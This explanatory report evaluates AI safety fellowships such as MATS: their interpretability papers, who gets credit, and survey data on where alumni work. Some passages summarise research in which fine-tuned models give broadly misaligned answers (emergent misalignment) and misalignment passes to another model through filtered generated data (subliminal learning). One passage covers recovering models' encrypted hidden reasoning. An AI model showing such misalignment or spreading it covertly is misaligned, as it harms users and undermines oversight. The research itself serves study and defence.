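*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examines what inside a chatbot's model determines whether it says it doesn't know or invents an answer when asked, for example, about the career of a basketball player who doesn't exist. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues did the research at MATS, with Nanda as a co-author.

The researchers collected the names of players, films, cities and songs, then asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about each one. They counted a name as known if a model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got everything wrong, and they left out the cases in between. They admit this sorting is imperfect, since a model can guess correctly or know other facts about a name.

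Next they looked for SAE features that separated the two groups. For a feature that responds to unknown names, the score was

separation = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it.

A feature that responds to 80% of unknown players and 5% of known ones would score 0.75 for players. If it scored only 0.10 for songs, it would probably be detecting something specific to players. The researchers therefore ranked the features by their lowest score across the four types of name and kept the top one.

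The feature they chose responded to "Wilson Brown", an invented player, but not to LeBron James. It also responded to "Turquoise Submarine", an invented Beatles song. They also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the feature was more active on those as well.

They then used the feature as a steering vector. When they strengthened it, the smaller Gemma model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it could also answer that it did not know a famous player. Strengthening the feature for known names could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, but reduced refusals only slightly on average. These effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also steered with ten random features for comparison.

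The researchers partly explained how this works. Some attention heads normally attend to an earlier name and retrieve facts about it, but they attend less to names the model doesn't recognise. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to a known name.

The SAEs learned their features from Gemma before Google trained it as a chatbot, yet those features still affected the chatbot's refusals. Chat training therefore seems to have reused an ability the model already had. This would have been hard to find by studying only the chatbot's answers.

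The researchers steered the model by adding vectors about twice as long as the activations they were changing, so the experiment doesn't show how much the feature matters at its normal strength. They got better evidence from another test, in which the model refused far less often when they stopped it from using the "unknown" direction at all. They also point out that recognising names doesn't imply any broader kind of self-knowledge.

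In a separate experiment, they found a feature that helped predict whether an answer would be wrong, with an AUC of 0.73 (chance is 0.5). This is useful for research but much too weak for a company that wants to catch invented facts reliably.

According to Nanda, the paper earned a talk at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Obeso and Ferrando then worked with Andy Arditi, Nanda and others on detecting invented facts directly. MATS dates that paper 10 March 2026. The researchers trained probes on responses they had labelled, rather than relying on SAE features. Some of these responses came from a model with 70 billion parameters. Although the labels covered only names and similar details, the probes could also detect wrong answers to mathematical problems. Labelling was expensive, but labelled responses from one model could be used to train effective probes for others.

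The newer paper explains less about why models make things up, but its method is closer to something a company could use. The researchers began with an SAE in 2024 and then used probes for the practical task, which also fits Nanda's later preference for simple methods.

Obeso and Arditi had also worked with Nanda on an earlier paper, which found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses harmful requests.

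### Other subjects, and results from 2026

Some of the best-known work comes from other streams. Nina Panickssery, a scholar mentored by Evan Hubinger in summer 2023, published a method for steering the Llama 2 models. The paper describing it won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a major language-technology conference.

In summer 2025, some of Nanda's scholars studied emergent misalignment, the general bad behaviour that can follow narrow training. Nanda said they had helped to explain it by halfway through the programme, and that MIT Technology Review had interviewed them. He also cites work on preventing it by using interpretability to influence what a model learns, without changing the training data.

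*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three misaligned models, one trained on medicine, one on finance and one on sport. Each model responded eight times to each of 168 prompts about other subjects. The medical model gave misaligned responses 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

The researchers also used fixed pairs of answers, one good and one bad, to measure how training had changed the answers' relative probabilities. For each model, the bad answer had become relatively more likely in at least 49 of the 50 main pairs. But the medical model had generated all the answers, so this is weaker evidence about the other two models than their own responses. Similar behaviour also doesn't prove that the models share a circuit, since different mechanisms can produce the same bad answers.

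Some Anthropic fellows discovered a related effect, which they call subliminal learning. They used a model with a preference for owls to generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Misalignment could spread in the same way, even after the researchers carefully filtered the data. The effect requires both models to come from the same base model.

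This result matters to anyone who trains one model on another's output. The basic experiment doesn't require looking inside either model, so strictly speaking it isn't mechanistic interpretability, but it gives interpretability researchers something to explain.

Two MATS scholars and six co-authors published security research in 2026. Companies often hide their models' full reasoning by sending it to users in encrypted form. According to MATS, the team found a way to recover this reasoning from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They tested it on 315,320 encrypted blocks that people had posted publicly, apparently without realising what they contained, and recovered 182 passwords or other credentials. They told the companies and proposed fixes.

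### Who did what?

Machine-learning papers usually list the people who did most of the work first and the supervisor last. Dunefsky and Chlenski are marked as equal contributors on one paper, and Ferrando and Obeso on another, with Nanda last on both. The absorption paper has four joint first authors, which fits LASR's practice of working in teams, and their LASR mentor, Joseph Bloom, is last.

The hours suggest a similar division of work. In Nanda's stream, a pair of scholars works for about 960 hours over the 12 weeks and meets with him for 18 hours, so the scholars must do nearly all the coding, experiments and analysis. But a mentor can change a project's direction in one of those hours, so neither the hours nor the order of names shows who had the crucial idea.

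Before the transcoder paper, two other groups had proposed something similar without exploring it in detail. Dunefsky and colleagues thank Joshua Batson, an Anthropic researcher, for a discussion that first inspired them to investigate transcoders. They developed the idea into a method for tracing circuits, tested it and released their code, along with a transcoder for each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. Anthropic later published well-known papers on transcoders, so the lab and the scholars evidently influenced each other.

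MATS lists Dunefsky and colleagues' paper as work by its scholars. According to the first public write-up, they did the work in Nanda's winter 2023-24 stream and during an extension. The paper's acknowledgements list the people who paid for the work but not MATS, so a search of acknowledgements for "MATS" would miss it.

Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge more help from others. They thank Wes Gurnee, who had been in Nanda's first stream, for early discussions that helped shape the project, and several others for advice during MATS. They also relied on SAEs that Google DeepMind had released and that two co-authors, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, had helped create.

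In the Anthropic Fellows Program, mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and develop it with them. A successful paper may therefore be better evidence of a fellow's ability to carry out research than of their ability to think of a question. Some mentors work outside Anthropic, such as Owain Evans, who supervised the project on subliminal learning jointly with Anthropic's Sam Marks.

Programmes have a reason to credit their participants generously. Anthropic's own researchers published the attribution graph method in March 2025, and its fellows made a substantial contribution by building software for outsiders to use it. Anthropic now describes the fellows as having both introduced the method and made it public.

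MATS is more careful when it says that its scholars "helped develop" research agendas such as SAEs and emergent misalignment. Scholars did important work on both, as did researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. Programmes can also claim the same paper, so adding up their totals could count some papers twice. For example, MATS mentions the absorption paper in its profile of Bloom, who was a MATS scholar before he mentored the paper's team at LASR.

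Each paper could settle many of these questions by ending with a short statement of who proposed the project, who ran each experiment and who wrote the text. An equal-contribution mark shows only that the scholars thought they had contributed equally.

### Projects that did not work out

Scholars often mention failures only in passing. In a comment on *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*, an early account of the transcoder work, one of the researchers says that trying to train a transcoder with the help of an existing SAE "didn't quite work out". The researcher also knew of at least one other group at MATS working on a similar idea. Such a comment could save that group time, but few people would find it.

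Some negative results become papers. Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed that two published circuits failed on ordinary examples, and the absorption paper is largely about how SAEs fail. These papers have clear lessons for other researchers. It is much harder to publish a project in which a scholar looked for a circuit for ten weeks and found nothing, because it is unclear whether the circuit doesn't exist or the scholar made a mistake.

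Other projects succeed and then lose much of their relevance. A scholar who spent months of 2024 on small improvements to SAEs might have seen interest in them fade before the paper passed peer review. The results could still be correct and useful to people who work on SAEs, but fewer people would read them than the scholar expected.

Some of the papers described above have stayed more useful than others as research fashions have changed. Few researchers still care how GPT-2 small chooses a year, but many use transcoders. The absorption paper depends more directly on SAEs, but it probably remains somewhat useful because it explains a problem that anyone returning to SAEs would face. In general, methods and warnings seem to stay useful longer than detailed explanations of one small model.

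Famous papers are a poor guide to the typical project. The five best-known papers out of 220 would be about 2% of the published work and would leave out all unpublished work. Those five could be brilliant even if most scholars had achieved very little. Many of the famous papers also come from Nanda's stream, which is far from typical.

All of these projects were full-time, too, so a part-time SPAR participant shouldn't expect to produce a paper like Ferrando's in one round.

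The figures for individual scholars avoid some of these problems because they include people who published nothing. In the summer 2025 round, 39 of the 96 scholars in the table had no publication when MATS counted. Some may have been waiting for peer review, and others may have written a blog post or abandoned a bad idea. A few may have joined a company before finishing their paper.

A programme could find out what usually happens to scholars' projects by choosing 20 scholars at random from one round and following all their projects for two years. It would record which questions they abandoned and why, what they wrote up informally, and whether anyone later confirmed their results. The sample would be small, but it would include projects that nobody has a reason to advertise.

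## Where do scholars go, and how much is due to the programme?

MATS reports that about four in five of its alumni work on AI safety. The figure is plausible, but it doesn't measure how many would be doing the same work if MATS had turned them down.

### The 2024 survey

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, from the trial in late 2021 to the summer 2023 programme. Seventy-two (46%) replied.

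At that point, 49% of them were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS adds these together to get 78%. More than a third of that 78% therefore had no employer in the field, and could have been living on anything from a comfortable grant to savings between applications. One respondent had spent years applying for AI safety jobs and found short-term grants too stressful. Others had gone back to a PhD or taken a postdoc in an unrelated subject.

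Of the 72 respondents, about 39 (54%) had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. MATS also reports that 64% of those in this group who gave details accepted an offer, so at most 25 of the 72 respondents (35%) accepted a job this way.

MATS reports that 68% of respondents, about 49 people, had published alignment research during or since the programme. The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers share their work, so 68% is not the share who published conference papers.

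MATS says that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Since only 68% had published, this must be a share of those who had published, or about 38 people if they all answered. The figure also combines two very different answers, since someone who thinks there was a one in ten chance that they would never have written their paper could honestly tick "possibly".

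In other, more specific answers, 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% said it had made their publication much better. These claims are more modest than the 78% figure, and people can probably judge them more reliably.

### The people who didn't reply

If 72 people were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni and 85 of them didn't reply. The share of all alumni who had published is

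0.46 × 0.68 + 0.54 × *p*,

where *p* is the share of non-respondents who had published. If none of them had, the true figure is 31%. If all of them had, it is 85%. If 40% of them had, it is 53%.

The same calculation for people working on alignment gives a range of 36% to 90%. Neither end is realistic, but people are probably more likely to answer a survey from their old programme if things have gone well, so the true figures are more likely to be below the reported ones than above.

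A later survey, which 123 MATS alumni chose to answer in the third quarter of 2025, gives some idea of how large this bias might be. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* covers several of the same rounds and records publications for whole cohorts, not just survey respondents.

The survey results cover 63 people from the three rounds from winter 2023-24 to winter 2024-25, and 49 of them (78%) reported a publication. That is only slightly more than the 47 or so who would have had one if the respondents had published at the same rate as their cohorts overall.

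This comparison makes the survey look a little more reliable than it is, because MATS compiled the publication record some months later, giving non-respondents longer to publish. The two sources also may not count the same things as publications. Still, the result makes the worst case, in which hardly any non-respondents had published, look very unlikely for these cohorts. The comparison doesn't cover jobs, so someone who published a paper at MATS and then left for an unrelated career would look like a success in both sources.

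### What the 80% covers

Several counts since then have arrived at almost the same figure, but they cover different people.

| Source | People covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 alumni of the first four programmes | 78% working on alignment, including independent researchers |
| Dhan, for summer 2026 applicants | MATS alumni who finished before 2025 | 80% work on AI safety |
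| Kidd, January 2026 | all 446 MATS scholars to date | 80% in AI safety jobs, including independent researchers with grants |
| Clay | 647 people from nine fellowships | about 80% work in AI safety |

Dhan, who works in operations at MATS, gave the figure in an advertisement for the summer 2026 programme. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, gave his in an interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Kidd first called the positions "permanent jobs", then said that some of the people he counted were independent researchers living on grants. He also said that 98% of alumni had some kind of employment.

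Both statements can be exactly right only if people who finished in 2025 did just as well as those who had been out for longer. The totals differ by about 80 people, since 80% of 446 is 357, while 80% of the roughly 344 scholars MATS had supported by late 2024 is about 275.

Neither Dhan nor Kidd says how MATS got the 80% figure. In 2024 a reader of the alumni survey asked how many scholars had gone to the large labs, and MATS replied that it was separately researching where each alumnus worked, because this information was usually public. The figure may come from that research. If so, non-response matters much less than in the survey, but someone still had to decide which jobs counted as AI safety.

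Christopher Clay, an outside researcher, faced the same problem in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* He collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, a third of them from MATS, and estimated that about 80% were working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. When readers were surprised by the high figure, he said he had worked quickly and without a formal definition, and he describes the result as directional. His data are also biased because people who have left the field have less reason to list an AI safety fellowship on LinkedIn.

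The employment figures in MATS's 2025 survey aren't usable, although it should have been the best source on recent jobs. The results by cohort imply that 95% of respondents worked at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a frontier lab (a company developing the most advanced models), but the written conclusion gives "50–80%+" for AI safety organisations. Also, about a third of the respondents in those results came from the summer 2025 programme, which had just ended or was still running when they answered.

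### Interpretability, and programmes other than MATS

None of these counts separates interpretability scholars from other scholars. The best figures for interpretability scholars come from Neel Nanda, who reported in August 2025 that seven of his former scholars were doing interpretability research at frontier labs and that two others led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

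Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers by then, so these nine are 18%. That is the minimum share who stayed in the field, since he was listing achievements for prospective applicants and didn't say what the other 41 were doing. Some had not finished the programme. Others may have been doing interpretability at a university or non-profit, or may have left the field.

One of the seven is Arthur Conmy, who leads an applied interpretability team at Google DeepMind and works for Nanda. It makes sense for mentors to hire their scholars, because a mentor who has supervised someone's research for months knows far more about them than an interviewer can learn in a day. But DeepMind would presumably have hired someone else for the job, so the field gained only the difference between Conmy and the next candidate.

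Clay's nine fellowships include Pivotal, with 67 profiles, and PIBBSS, with 31, but he doesn't give a separate employment rate for either. He does report that ten of the Pivotal alumni (15%), three from PIBBSS (10%) and 15 of the 218 from MATS (7%) went on to another fellowship. Clay thought the overall rate of 11% suggested some inefficiency, because none of these programmes is meant to prepare people for the others. A reader replied that some people need six months to change careers instead of three, which seems reasonable, especially if the second fellowship has a better mentor for what they want to do.

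LASR Labs, SPAR and ARENA are not among the nine, so the 80% doesn't cover them. But Clay found 13 people who had moved directly between SPAR and MATS, nine between AI Safety Camp and MATS, and seven between ARENA and MATS. He counted moves in both directions, though most were probably towards MATS, which is harder to get into and takes more time. The real numbers are likely to be higher, since Clay expects people to leave less competitive programmes off their profiles. MATS is therefore a realistic next step for SPAR and ARENA participants, and an employment rate measured a few months after either programme would not capture the programme's effect on people who went on to MATS.

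### Would they have got there anyway?

Suppose 80 of 100 scholars work on AI safety two years after a programme. If 70 of them would have done so without it, the programme added 10 people to the field. If only 30 would have, it added 50. A survey of alumni would show 80% in both cases.

The counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened to the scholars and what would have happened to the same people without the programme. Nobody can observe the second outcome, but many scholars would probably have done well anyway. MATS chooses roughly one applicant in 20 and looks for people who already seem likely to become good researchers. Scholars who had published before they arrived were also more likely to publish afterwards.

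Many scholars were also already close to the field. In 2023 MATS wrote that it advertised mainly by word of mouth, on AI safety job boards and in online AI safety groups, and that its scholars generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities. Someone who regularly reads an AI safety job board has a decent chance of entering the field without the programme.

Kidd has argued that the alternatives are worse than this suggests. When MATS was accepting about 15% of applicants, he wrote that many rejected applicants were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with AI safety experience, who still couldn't find anything better to do. He thinks MATS scholars should be compared with junior researchers who get a grant, move to a city with other researchers and hope to find a mentor. He also said scholars with previous AI safety experience generally thought MATS was much better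 than their other options.

This was probably a fair description of people's choices in the early years. By 2026 a rejected applicant could try LASR, Pivotal or a lab's own fellowship, so the effect of getting into MATS in particular has probably fallen, even if mentoring is as valuable as ever. The 2024 survey covers people who applied when there were fewer alternatives and MATS was much easier to get into, so their answers about its effect on their careers may not hold for someone applying now.

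If an applicant declines a place, MATS can offer it to someone on the waiting list, who may be almost as good. The programme could therefore have a large effect on the field even if any one scholar's decision to join makes only a small difference.

### What alumni say helped

Alumni can describe what they got from the programme, though they can't know what would have happened without it. In the 2024 survey, 82% said their peers were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. Sixty-three per cent had met a research collaborator and 54% a mentor or adviser, while 15% had made none of the kinds of connection that MATS asked about. The least helpful mentors tended to have little time or little experience of mentoring.

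MATS also asked how the programme had helped people get hired. The most common answer was better research or technical skills (49%), followed by "legible career capital" (38%), meaning things an employer can easily recognise, such as a paper or a well-known programme on a CV. Only 8% said MATS hadn't contributed.

The 2025 survey is consistent with this, as skills rank first in its underlying counts. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* summarises the survey differently, saying that alumni mostly credited connections and stronger CVs, not direct skill development.

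| What alumni credited in 2025 | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

The summary makes more sense if connections, references and CVs count as one group, with 75 mentions in total. But some people will have ticked more than one of these, and splitting skills into "research" and "technical" might also have raised the total for skills. Skills came first in both surveys, narrowly ahead of help in getting noticed.

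If MATS teaches people to design better experiments, the field's research improves, but if it mainly gives them a credential that persuades employers to choose them over equally good candidates, they benefit and the field gains little.

Credentials still have value. Kidd says that employers want a reference from someone they trust and evidence of good research, and a programme can provide both for people who have no contacts in the field. This helps employers who would otherwise have hired a worse candidate or nobody. Kidd also counts MATS's demanding selection process as part of the credential. Employers could get that part of the benefit as soon as MATS sends out its offers, before the training starts.

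Some alumni described downsides. One said they would probably have become a better engineer by staying in their job, and another had slightly strained their relationship with their PhD supervisor by leaving temporarily to work on something unrelated. A third said writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk took a lot of research time. Another wished they had attended a year later, because they had since learned more machine learning at ARENA. One found MATS slightly negative overall because it made them feel they didn't belong in AI safety, though they wondered whether this was useful to find out.

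Someone who discovers in 12 weeks that they dislike research may have gained more from the programme than someone who was always going to join a lab, but they count as a failure in employment statistics such as the 80% figure.

### Comparing scholars with people who just missed

A better estimate would compare scholars with applicants who almost got in. MATS already has much of the information needed, because streams rank candidates and those who narrowly miss out go on a waiting list, which included 63 people for summer 2026.

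The last person to get an offer from a stream and the first person on its waiting list are probably about equally promising, at least to the mentor who ranked them. If MATS followed these pairs across its streams for two years, much of the difference between the two groups' careers would be due to the offer. Statisticians use this method, called a regression discontinuity design, to study scholarships and selective schools.

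Suppose that after two years 70% of the 60 lowest-ranked people with offers worked on AI safety, compared with 50% of the 63 on the waiting list. With so few people, chance alone could easily shift that difference of 20 percentage points by 17 points either way. MATS would have to combine several cohorts to get a useful answer.

It would also have to allow for people who decline offers and people who get in from the waiting list. If 85% of the offer group and 10% of the waiting-list group took part, an offer raised participation by 75 percentage points. The estimated effect of taking part would then be 0.20 / 0.75, or about 27 points, for people who joined only because they had an offer.

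This would measure the effect on borderline candidates. It would be weak evidence about the strongest scholars, who might have succeeded anyway or might have gained more from a good mentor than anyone else. It would also compare MATS with whatever the people on the waiting list did instead. If half of them joined Pivotal or LASR, or got into MATS the following year, a small difference wouldn't show that mentoring was useless, because several programmes could be equally good.

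Competition for jobs could make the programme's effect look too large. If an admitted scholar gets a job that would otherwise have gone to someone on the waiting list, the admitted group gains a researcher and the waiting-list group loses one, but the field has no more researchers than before. Kidd's account of the job market suggests this may not happen often. He says organisations have money and vacancies but can't find enough people good enough to hire. If he is right, someone whom MATS brings up to that standard fills a job that would have stayed empty.

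MATS could also compare people just above and just below the composite score cutoff for the third stage of selection. This comparison would include more people but be less informative, because most people just above the cutoff didn't get a place either, so the two groups would differ very little in how many attended MATS.

A lottery would be the cleanest way to measure the programme's effect. When a mentor can't choose between two candidates for the last place, MATS could pick one at random and follow both. Very few mentors would have to accept someone they didn't want. After several rounds, MATS could compare the careers of the candidates it picked with those of the candidates it didn't, which an alumni survey can't do because it covers only people who took part.

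An organiser has suggested a different study that would follow participants of several programmes over time, and expects SPAR's participants to have had much less impact on average than MATS's. That is probably true, but SPAR is part-time and accepts about three times as many people as MATS. A critic replied that such a result would show only that MATS's selection was better than accepting everyone.

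### Is a job at a large lab a success?

MATS counts a scholar who joins a lab's safety team as working on AI safety. Many of its mentors would welcome that outcome, and some expect it. Mentors of the winter 2023-24 cohort thought 41% of the 56 scholars they assessed could get a job offer from such a team.

Labs want to hire these scholars. According to Kidd, Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year as of January 2026. Researchers inside a company can study its private models and may persuade colleagues to change how those models are trained or tested, which outsiders can rarely do.

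The case for joining a lab is weaker for interpretability than for some other subjects. Nanda has said that labs have some of the best interpretability teams, but Kidd points out that people at MATS and elsewhere keep producing excellent interpretability papers without the newest models. He thinks access to those models matters more for research on supervising models that are stronger than their supervisors. An interpretability scholar who joins a lab may get better colleagues, more computing power and a much higher salary, but they don't necessarily need its models.

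Critics worry that labs draw people away from independent work and into the companies creating the risk. One critic of MATS argues that labs have the most money to hire machine-learning researchers, so a programme that aims to place its scholars in jobs will gradually come to train the kind of person labs want. Such a programme could improve on every measure it tracks while producing fewer people who question whether the labs are doing the right thing.

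The difference in pay is large enough to make this plausible. Kidd guessed that a junior engineer on a lab's safety team might earn about $350,000 a year. He put research salaries at FAR.AI, a non-profit, at roughly $100,000 to $170,000, though he thought they might have risen. But some non-profits compete with the labs on pay, and he believed that METR, which tests what AI systems can do, offered more than $300,000 for most roles. Clay's finding that most alumni in the field work for non-profits also suggests that the labs haven't hired most of them, though it doesn't show whether the labs have hired the best.

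### How many work on capabilities?

In the 2024 survey, only one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities. This gives little support to the more serious criticism that these programmes train people who then make AI systems more powerful.

MATS first reported that 7% of respondents were working on AI capabilities, then corrected the figure. Of the five people originally counted, two hadn't finished the programme in the period covered and two had replied too late for the main results. Adding the late pair back gives three out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considers this misleading because it leaves out other people who replied late. Some people on labs' safety teams ticked both safety and capabilities, so the count may include people who aren't building stronger models.

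Non-response matters a great deal here because someone who has gone to work on capabilities may not want to tell an AI safety programme. If one in ten of the 85 non-respondents had gone to work on capabilities, the true figure would be about 6%, four times the reported figure.

Other estimates are higher. Clay thought that about 30 of his 647 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams, though some of them may work on policy or security. A MATS organiser has since written that, in the programme's own career data, eight alumni have safety jobs for every one in capabilities. That would put 11% of the people in those two kinds of job in capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.4% unless many of the capabilities group didn't answer the survey or changed jobs later.

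The organisers' defence allows for more than a few scholars going into capabilities work. In 2023 MATS argued that most of its scholars were postgraduates in technical subjects who would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway. It also deliberately paid less than an industry internship, partly to discourage people who only wanted a career in AI. And it estimated that adding one typical scholar to safety work mattered as much as adding five to ten typical capabilities researchers, because safety had more easy problems left to solve and most capabilities researchers worked on things like image generation.

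If the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers really is eight to one, and one safety researcher outweighs even five capabilities researchers, the benefits are 40 times the harms. The organiser who gave that ratio now thinks one safety researcher probably outweighs about 100, though they said ten was also a reasonable estimate.

These weights are guesses about the typical capabilities researcher. But an alumnus who joins a frontier lab to train its next model could easily do more to speed up AI than a hundred people working on image generation. MATS is less responsible for alumni who work on capabilities if they would have worked in AI anyway, but it also deserves less credit for alumni who work on safety if many scholars were already committed to it.

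Job titles also don't show an important part of the dispute, which is that safety research can itself make AI more useful. Kidd's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers developed it to make models do what people want, and it helped turn the models into popular products. Kidd says that "all safety work is capabilities work", and is undecided about whether this method did more harm than good. He thinks market forces will lead companies to build very powerful AI anyway, so the best hope is to make safe systems competitive.

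A commenter on the alumni figures made the same point as an objection, arguing that research that makes today's models reliable enough to deploy widely may bring much more powerful models closer without making them safer. Every survey would still count the people doing that research as working on safety.

This objection is serious, but avoiding the labs doesn't resolve it. An independent researcher who publishes a method for controlling a model's behaviour makes it available to every lab. Whether research mostly helps with safety depends more on the project than on the employer, and mentors influence the choice of project long before a scholar looks for a job.

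Some funders think the benefits clearly outweigh the harms. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a staff member at Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, argues that recruiting and training people for this field has been extremely valuable. In a related discussion, a defender of such programmes said that anyone who blames earlier recruitment efforts for the existence of the labs must count the benefits just as broadly. That is fair, but it makes the question much harder to settle, because nobody knows what the AI industry would look like if no one had tried to recruit people to work on AI safety.
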